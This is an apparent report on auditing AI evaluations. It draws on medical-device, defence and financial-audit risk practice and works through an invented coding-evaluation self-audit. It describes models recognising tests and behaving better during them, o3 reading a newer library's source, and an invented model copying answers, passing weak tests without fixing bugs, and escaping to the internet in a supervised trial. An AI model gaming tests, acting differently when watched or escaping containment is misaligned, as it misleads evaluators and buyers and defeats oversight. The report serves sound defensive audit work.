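ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires a manufacturer to deal with each risk separately and then weigh the overall residual risk (all remaining risks taken together) against the benefits of the device's intended use. A risk register can easily omit this second step. The manufacturer must choose the method and criteria for this judgment beforehand. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so senior management has to decide how to set one.

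A favourable result therefore means that the manufacturer has judged the device's benefits to justify its remaining risks, and has accepted those risks. It must then disclose the significant residual risks in the documents supplied with the device. If the overall risk is too high, the manufacturer can add safeguards, change the device or narrow its intended use. An evaluator can do the equivalent of narrowing the intended use by publishing a narrower claim.

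The overall judgment matters because risks that are acceptable one at a time add up. Suppose an evaluator accepts 20 risks, each with a 1% chance of making the published score materially wrong. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The combined risk might be unreasonable even if each acceptance is reasonable on its own. An evaluator could adopt this step with little extra work by adding a final entry to the register for all the accepted risks together and having the most senior signatory decide whether to accept them.

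ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to control a risk, with safer design first, protective measures second, and information for users last. By that ranking, an evaluator should move the reference answers to another machine before considering a caveat about contamination. The trial in which limitations sections barely changed clinicians' confidence suggests that the ranking is right.

Manufacturers must keep collecting information after a medical device goes on sale and reassess its risks when necessary. In the EU, an accredited outside organisation called a notified body must review high-risk products, and authorities can order recalls. This system failed when the French company PIP filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone and TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that certified its quality system, didn't detect it. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no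 general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine the devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. Patients therefore couldn't infer from the certificate that anyone had checked the silicone.

### Who may accept a risk in defence

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) gives US defence programmes a standard method for finding, classifying and reducing hazards. Engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability, which together determine its level of risk:

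| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A risk's level determines who may accept it. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a page on a defence-acquisition website, notes that the standard leaves the list of authorities to a separate instruction. The 2015 version of that instruction assigned acceptance of high risks to the component acquisition executive (the senior acquisition official of a military department or agency), serious risks to a program executive officer, and medium and low risks to the program manager. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88* (2020) has since replaced the part that contained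 the list, so the current rules may differ.

A defence programme claims only that it has identified the hazard, reduced it where possible, and obtained a decision about the remaining risk from the right person. That decision must come before any people, equipment or surroundings are exposed to the hazard. The programme discloses the risk to the people who will use the system. The standard, as reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, requires their representative to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. A similar representative could give the outside approval that containment risks in AI evaluation need.

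If accident reports, user feedback or experience with similar systems show that a risk is higher than people thought, somebody has to accept the revised risk. Under such a rule, the UK AI Security Institute would have had to reconsider its decision on internet access when OpenAI disclosed its breach, four days before the institute's own incident began.

The matrix lets an estimate of probability determine who can accept a risk, which would be a bigger problem in AI evaluation. The decision to accept a catastrophic hazard goes to the most senior official if engineers rate it "occasional", but to the program manager, who is also responsible for the schedule, if they rate it "improbable". Aircraft engineers often have failure data to support these ratings. Few evaluators know how often agents escape from a given environment, so an optimistic guess could move the decision down two levels. Until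 evaluators have better data, they should assign the decision by severity alone.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues draws on several of these fields to propose audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. These would be wider than pipeline audits, covering security, computing hardware and decision-making as well as tests. To show how much confidence an audit deserves, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

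| Level | Typical engagement | Access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through its programming interface, plus some internal information | Intentional concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
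| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, but they acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't call work at this level an audit.

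The "what it can still miss" column is the most useful part of the scheme for a pipeline auditor. An AAL-1 report should make clear that the auditor took most of the company's statements on trust, whereas a financial audit's "reasonable assurance" is worded the same whether or not the company is lying.

The paper also compares third-party assessment of AI, as it stood in December 2025, with practice in other industries. It finds that features common elsewhere were missing or rare:

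- Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users.
- They worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and some developers' reports didn't even name them.
- They assessed a system once, and developers often updated it without giving them access for a new assessment.
- They concentrated on models and rarely examined a company's safeguards or safety culture.
- Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

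Brundage and colleagues relied on their own experience where they found no published source. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would gain from more auditing. The main findings are still credible, since the gaps in company reports and METR's own accounts of its restrictions support them. METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 went deeper than most earlier work, but both followed serious incidents and took place on terms the companies had agreed to.

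### Missing standards and systems that notice the test

An accountant compares a company's books with rules that the company didn't write. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Patel is unsure what a security requirement for a machine-learning component should contain, because a laboratory can't reduce the component's behaviour to a list and check each item.

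Accounting's clean opinion doesn't transfer to model safety, because nobody has agreed on the rules that a "fair" account of safety would follow. The security target used in security certification does transfer, because an evaluator can write down the model version, harness, tasks and intended claim before the test, and an auditor can compare the published result with that document. The evaluator might still leave out the difficult parts, which is Patel's first class of failure. A minimum list of contents, such as STREAM's for chemical and biological tests, would make omissions easier to spot.

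Another difference is that a model might recognise a test and behave better during it, which a router would not do. GPT-5.5 sometimes seemed to recognise tests. Similar problems occur in older fields. Companies deceive their auditors, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Official tests missed this for years, until researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. These precedents give reason to expect that a model able to recognise tests would also get past routine ones.

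Financial audits depend on sampling. If the agent can't alter the logs, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts from 10,000 finished runs learns something about the other 9,900, because finished runs can't change in response to the audit. An evaluator who runs 100 new tests learns much less about how the model will behave in real use if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Reasonable assurance is therefore a realistic goal for the claim that an evaluator ran and scored a test as described, but not yet for a claim about how the model will behave after release.

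### Changing versions and dependence on developers

Certified products already have trouble with updates. When a vendor releases a security patch, customers can either install it and run an uncertified version or keep the certified version with a known flaw. Patel notes that when software changes every week, an evaluation that takes months certifies a version that is out of date before the certificate appears. One proposal is to certify the process that produces new versions and test a sample of them. Another is to certify a small, stable core. Neither exists in a workable form, and both would make a certificate mean less than it does now.

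Although certificates that stay valid for years are unsuitable given this difference, the rule that a result covers one version in one configuration still applies, and is probably the best thing to borrow from the Common Criteria. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit conclusion list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Users would then need to know when something has changed. For certified devices, Patel prefers a command that reports whether the device is still in its evaluated configuration. A model's interface could similarly return an identifier for the exact model, system prompt and safeguards in use, which a buyer could compare with the evaluation report. The buyer would still have to trust the developer's identifier. Auditors at AAL-2 would independently check whether the deployed model matches the audited one by comparing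 statistical patterns in their outputs.

AI evaluators depend on the developers they assess, as assessors in some other fields do. Vendors choose their Common Criteria laboratories, and companies pay their auditors. But a listed company needs an audit opinion, so a disclaimer of opinion hurts it. An AI developer can usually release a model without any outside opinion, and an evaluator who issues a disclaimer may lose access next time.

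Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, and cite the PCAOB's AS 3105 as a precedent. Under that standard, however, a refusal ordinarily leads to a disclaimer, in which the auditor expresses no opinion, rather than a finding against the company. This milder response suits AI evaluators better, because a refusal may have a legitimate security reason and doesn't reveal what the evaluator would have found. Evaluators can adopt the wording now, but it will put little pressure on developers until customers, insurers or regulators insist on an opinion.

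Such a requirement also needs an auditor who can resist the company. US regulators had long required approval of new aircraft, but they delegated so much of the work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. In an internal survey of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from management. Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems only after two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, had killed 346 people.

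## A worked example: one coding evaluation from threat table to limitations page

Most evaluators will have to audit their own pipelines until customers or regulators insist on outside audits. The example below follows one self-audit from start to finish. The evaluation is invented, and so are its numbers unless a source is named.

Model M attempts 200 security repair tasks once each, with one harness, and the scorer passes 120 of the attempts (60%). The evaluator wants to publish a score that buyers can use as a rough screen for which models to examine more closely.

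### The threat table

The evaluator fills in this table after the runs and the transcript review. The table uses the four codes from the leaderboard audit, so missing evidence never counts as "closed".

| Row | Threat or failure mode | Mitigation | Evidence | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training exposure: M trained on published repairs | Report the 60 newer tasks separately | The repairs for 140 tasks were public before M's training data ended. The developer hasn't said whether M trained on them | Partial |
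| 2 | Solution contamination: M reads a repair during the run | Delete each project's later history | In 17 passes, M copied the repair from a newer version of the project that a setup script had installed | Open |
| 3 | Containment: M reaches the internet | Install all software beforehand and remove the connection | The network boundary blocked every supervised escape attempt. Complete logs of all 200 runs show no outside connection | Closed |
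| 4 | Harness error: the harness cuts off or damages an attempt | Fix the harness version and log every error | Nobody has compared the error log with the 80 failures | Unknown |
| 5 | Reviewer misses: an invalid pass stays in the score | Read every flagged pass and a random third of the others | 1 of the 30 unflagged passes that people read was invalid | Open |
| 6 | Scorer error: the tests accept a bad repair or reject a good one | Write a reference repair for each task and have three engineers review the tests | In 7 passes, M met the tests without removing the bug. Nobody has read the 80 failures | Open |

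The mitigation in row 2 is standard. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes deleting all history after the original bug report and blocking network access. But the answer can also be elsewhere in the environment. NIST describes how o3 used a package manager to install the latest version of a library and then read its source code. In the invented case, the setup script had already installed the newer version, so M didn't need a connection to find it.

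Row 6 shows why a mitigation needs separate evidence that it worked. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 1,699 problems from which OpenAI selected the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's later audit still found serious faults in at least 82 of those 500. Row 6 would also be better as two rows, because weak tests and overly strict tests need different repairs. The row for strict tests would be coded "unknown".

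### From 60% to 46.5%

Reviewer models flag 30 of the 120 passes. Two engineers read all 30 and confirm 24 as invalid, 17 because M copied the repair and 7 because it exploited weak tests. In the other six, M looked for an existing repair but found nothing, or found one only after finishing its own. The engineers keep these six passes, following a rule from *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in conversation with users. Under that rule, a flagged score is untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the verdict. An evaluator who counted any search for a solution as cheating, as Dreadnode did, would remove all 30.

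The engineers then read 30 of the 90 unflagged passes, chosen at random, and find one more invalid pass. Since they read a third of the group, each pass they read represents three, which suggests about 3 invalid passes in the 90. The corrected score is

(120 − 24 − 3) / 200 = 93 / 200 = 46.5%.

Financial auditors do the same calculation. In an example from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatements in 50 items out of 1,000 projects $60,000 for the whole group, then adds any errors from items examined in full. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* requires the total to include the auditor's best estimate of the error, not just the errors identified. The evaluator therefore shouldn't stop at the 25 known cases, which would give a score of 47.5%.

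An estimate based on one case in 30 is very uncertain. The 95% binomial interval for the rate extends up to about 17%, or about 15 invalid passes in the 90.

| Invalid passes among the 90 | Valid passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only the known case) | 95 | 47.5% |
| 3 (the projection) | 93 | 46.5% |
| 15 (the binomial upper limit) | 81 | 40.5% |

The binomial formula gives a slightly too high upper limit here, because it assumes the 30 passes are a sample from an unlimited supply. Accounting for the group's size of only 90 lowers the upper limit to 13, for a score of 41.5%. The evaluator publishes the more cautious 40.5%.

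This invented review is probably better than a real one would be. If there were 3 invalid passes in the 90, the reviewer models caught 24 of 27 (89%). *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* used a similar design, in which people read samples of flagged and unflagged transcripts and weighted the results by group size. Its two reviewer models caught 42% and 70% of the cases in which an agent had access to the answer, and 75% between them. But only 37% of the transcripts flagged by either model were real cases, compared with 80% here. If M's reviewer models had caught 75% of the invalid passes, there would be about 8 in the 90 and the score would be 44%.

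The invented rate of invalid passes, 27 of 200 runs (13.5%), is also high for a coding test. In *TensorBench* (2026), two judge models examined all 1,393 runs for patterns such as weakened tests and empty patches, and the rate was 1.5% or less for five of the seven agents. On SWE-bench Verified, NIST found at most five successful cases of any one type per model in 498 tasks. These studies searched for different behaviours, so they give only a rough idea of what is normal.

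The evaluator must also decide how to treat the invalid passes. Counting them as failures gives 46.5%, while discarding the runs gives 93 out of 173, or 53.8%. NIST suggests discarding such runs by hand when they are rare. When rule-breaking affects many tasks, it suggests building the check into the scoring so that the runs count as failures. Rule-breaking is common enough here to count them as failures. The 46.5% is therefore an estimate of what M demonstrated, and M might have repaired some of the 17 bugs whose fixes it copied by itself. To find out, the evaluator would have to remove the newer versions and rerun those tasks.

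### What the range leaves out

The range from 40.5% to 47.5% allows only for the possibility that the 30 passes are not typical of the 90. At least three other kinds of error could change the result.

The engineers may fail to recognise an invalid pass when they read it. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and reading more transcripts doesn't remove it. Suppose the engineers recognise 80% of the invalid passes they read, the cautious assumption about people in *Automated Transcript Analysis*. Their 24 confirmed cases then suggest that all 30 flagged passes were invalid, and the one case they found in the sample suggests about 4 among the 90 unflagged passes. The score falls to 43%, and the low end of the range to about 35%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct a score for a judge model's errors, but it assumes human judgments are correct,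 so its method can't account for invalid passes the engineers miss.

The engineers also read only the repairs that passed, so their review can only lower the score. *AS 2315* warns about the same problem in accounting, where an auditor can't find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones. If the tests wrongly rejected 8 correct repairs among the 80 failures, the score would be 4 points too low. Given how often OpenAI found overly strict tests, the lack of any review of failures is probably the most serious gap in the invented audit.

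Finally, another set of 200 tasks would give a different score. If these tasks were a random sample of similar bugs, the margin would be about 7 points either way, and combining it with the range above gives roughly 34% to 54%. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), an audit of one agent harness, also reports intervals that are conditional on the tasks sampled. NIST's report AI 800-3 describes a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and accuracy beyond the tested questions. But no statistical model can fix a biased selection of tasks. If the evaluator chose bugs that were easy to write tests for, even the wider range may not apply to security bugs in general.

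### Two accepted risks and one refusal

The evaluator had already written an acceptance record for training exposure, TD-07, based on the original 120 passes. Twenty of the 25 known invalid passes were on older tasks, so the record needs new figures. M now has 66 valid passes on the 140 older tasks (47%) and 29 on the 60 newer ones (48%). The pass rate on older tasks was 5 points higher than on newer ones and is now 1 point lower, with a 95% interval from −16 to +14. If the true gap were 14 points, exposure on 70% of the tasks would inflate the overall score by about 10 points, compared with 14 points in the first version.

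The second record covers reviewer misses. The table leaves out fields that repeat the calculations above.

| Field | TD-07, version 2 | RM-01, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat table row | 1 | 5 |
| Risk | M may have trained on the repairs for 140 tasks | Up to 15 of the 90 unflagged passes may be invalid |
| Largest effect covered | The score is 10 points too high | The score is 6 points too high |
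| Reason | The score is for rough screening, and buyers can see both pass rates | Buyers can see the low estimate, and reading the other 60 transcripts would take an engineer two weeks |
| Accepted by | The head of evaluations | The head of evaluations |
| Owner | The engineer who maintains the task set | The engineer who runs the transcript review |
| Expires | After six months | After three months |
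| Triggers for earlier review | M or the harness changes, M reproduces a repair from memory, or anyone wants to use the score for a safety decision | The harness changes, someone finds another missed case, or a buyer's cut-off is between 40% and 48% |

The reason in RM-01 is the weaker of the two. *Automated Transcript Analysis* calculates that reviewers who catch 80% of violations must read about 75 transcripts and find no violations to rule out a violation rate above 5%. This group has only 90 transcripts, so an evaluator who wants a firm limit might as well read them all. Skipping two weeks of work is reasonable for a screening score but not for a score that decides a purchase, so the cut-off is among the triggers.

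The head of evaluations also has to consider the two risks together. If both had their largest effect, the score would be 16 points too high and the true figure would be about 30%. This is unlikely, but a buyer who would be seriously harmed by an error that large shouldn't rely on the score.

The refused risk concerned row 3 and came up before the main runs. In a supervised trial, an engineer told M to try to escape, and M reached the internet through the service that agents used to install software. The team proposed keeping the service and monitoring its traffic, because removing it would delay the evaluation by four days. The head of evaluations refused, because an attack by M on a real website would harm a stranger.

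The team installed the required software in advance, removed the service and repeated the escape attempts before starting the 200 runs. The register records the proposal, the refusal and the reason, so that a later team that finds the offline setup inconvenient will know why it exists.

### The limitations page

Buyers see the limitations page but may never see the other two documents, so the page has to make sense without them. The row numbers are for auditors.

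> With harness version 7 and one attempt per task, Model M validly repaired an estimated 46.5% of these 200 security bugs. The figure could be as low as 40.5% if our review missed more invalid passes than we estimate. For similar bugs in general, the range is about 34% to 54%. These ranges do not allow for mistakes by our reviewers or for correct repairs that our tests rejected.
>
> 1. The score does not show how well M repairs bugs it has never seen, because the repairs for 140 of the 200 tasks were public before its training data ended. M passed 47% of those tasks and 48% of the newer ones. (Row 1)
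> 2. The clean network logs do not show that M would stay within its limits if it had internet access, because it had none. (Row 3)
> 3. The score does not show the most that M can achieve. We tested only one harness, and we have not checked whether it caused any of the 80 failures. (Row 4)
> 4. Our review does not show that every remaining pass is valid, because we read only 30 of the 90 passes that our reviewer models had not flagged. (Row 5)
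> 5. A pass does not show that a repair is ready to use. We found seven repairs that met our tests without removing the bug. (Row 6)

The third item matters most to anyone worried about what M could do for an attacker, because a different harness can raise a score a lot. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness, using the same model and the same 169 coding tasks. When the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work, the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. Lewis limited how much text the model could process at once, so the gain may be smaller with a higher limit.

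Row 2 has no item of its own because the evaluator removed the copied passes it found, and the fourth item covers any it may have missed. The opening paragraph addresses the most tempting mistake, applying 46.5% to all security bugs. The threat table had no row for an unrepresentative choice of tasks, so an evaluator who copied the non-claims from it without thinking about readers would have left out this non-claim.

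### A harness fault in 12 tasks

Two months later, an engineer working on another evaluation notices that the harness sometimes sends a task before the model server is ready. The server returns an error, which the harness records as a failed attempt. The logs show that this happened in 12 of M's 200 tasks. M never received those tasks, yet all 12 count among its 80 failures.

Real evaluations have had similar faults. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), a server returned errors because it wasn't ready. The software treated these errors as permanent skips, which dropped about 20% of the episodes in the affected batches. The researchers quarantined those episodes and collected them again after fixing the readiness check. They also excluded infrastructure errors from the denominators of their scores.

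M's evaluator can do the same. Without the 12 tasks, the score is 93 out of 188, or 49.5%. This is a reasonable figure to publish temporarily, but it assumes that the missing tasks were about as hard as the others. The evaluator therefore fixes the fault and runs the 12 tasks again. M passes six, and the engineers read all six transcripts and reject one. The new score is

(93 + 5) / 200 = 49%,

and the range for missed invalid passes moves from 40.5–47.5% to 43–50%.

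| Document | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Threat table | Row 4, harness error: unknown | Two rows. Server errors counted as failures: closed, after the fix and a check of all 200 logs. Other harness errors: unknown |
| Acceptance records | TD-07 and RM-01. No record for row 4 | The head of evaluations reviews both records, because the harness changed, and adds one for other harness errors |
| Limitations page | 46.5%. Nobody has checked whether the harness caused any failures | 49%, with a dated correction. The harness had caused 12 failures, and nobody has checked for other kinds of harness error |

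Both existing acceptances remain in place after the review. Three of the five new valid passes are on older tasks and two are on newer ones, so the gap between the groups hardly changes and stays within the 10-point limit in TD-07. RM-01 keeps its 6-point limit because the engineers read every new pass.

The missing record for row 4 is a more serious problem than the fault itself. The evaluator coded the row "unknown" and published without anyone deciding to accept the risk. Comparing the table with the acceptance records before publication would have exposed this in a few minutes, along with the strict tests in row 6, which still have no record. Before publishing a result, the evaluator now requires every row that isn't closed to have an acceptance record or a repair under way.

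The old entries stay in the register with their dates. The fault was traceable only because the logs recorded which version of the harness each attempt used. *Position* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards require every submission to state the versions of the model, harness, environment and dataset. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* argues that a score table should also report the instrument's failure rate, which for M's first run was 12 in 200, or 6%.

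The correction could also change a purchasing decision. A buyer with a cut-off of 48% would have rejected M based on the first version of the page, which gave an estimate of 46.5%. The new estimate is above that cut-off, so the evaluator should contact the buyers it knows about as well as correct the page.
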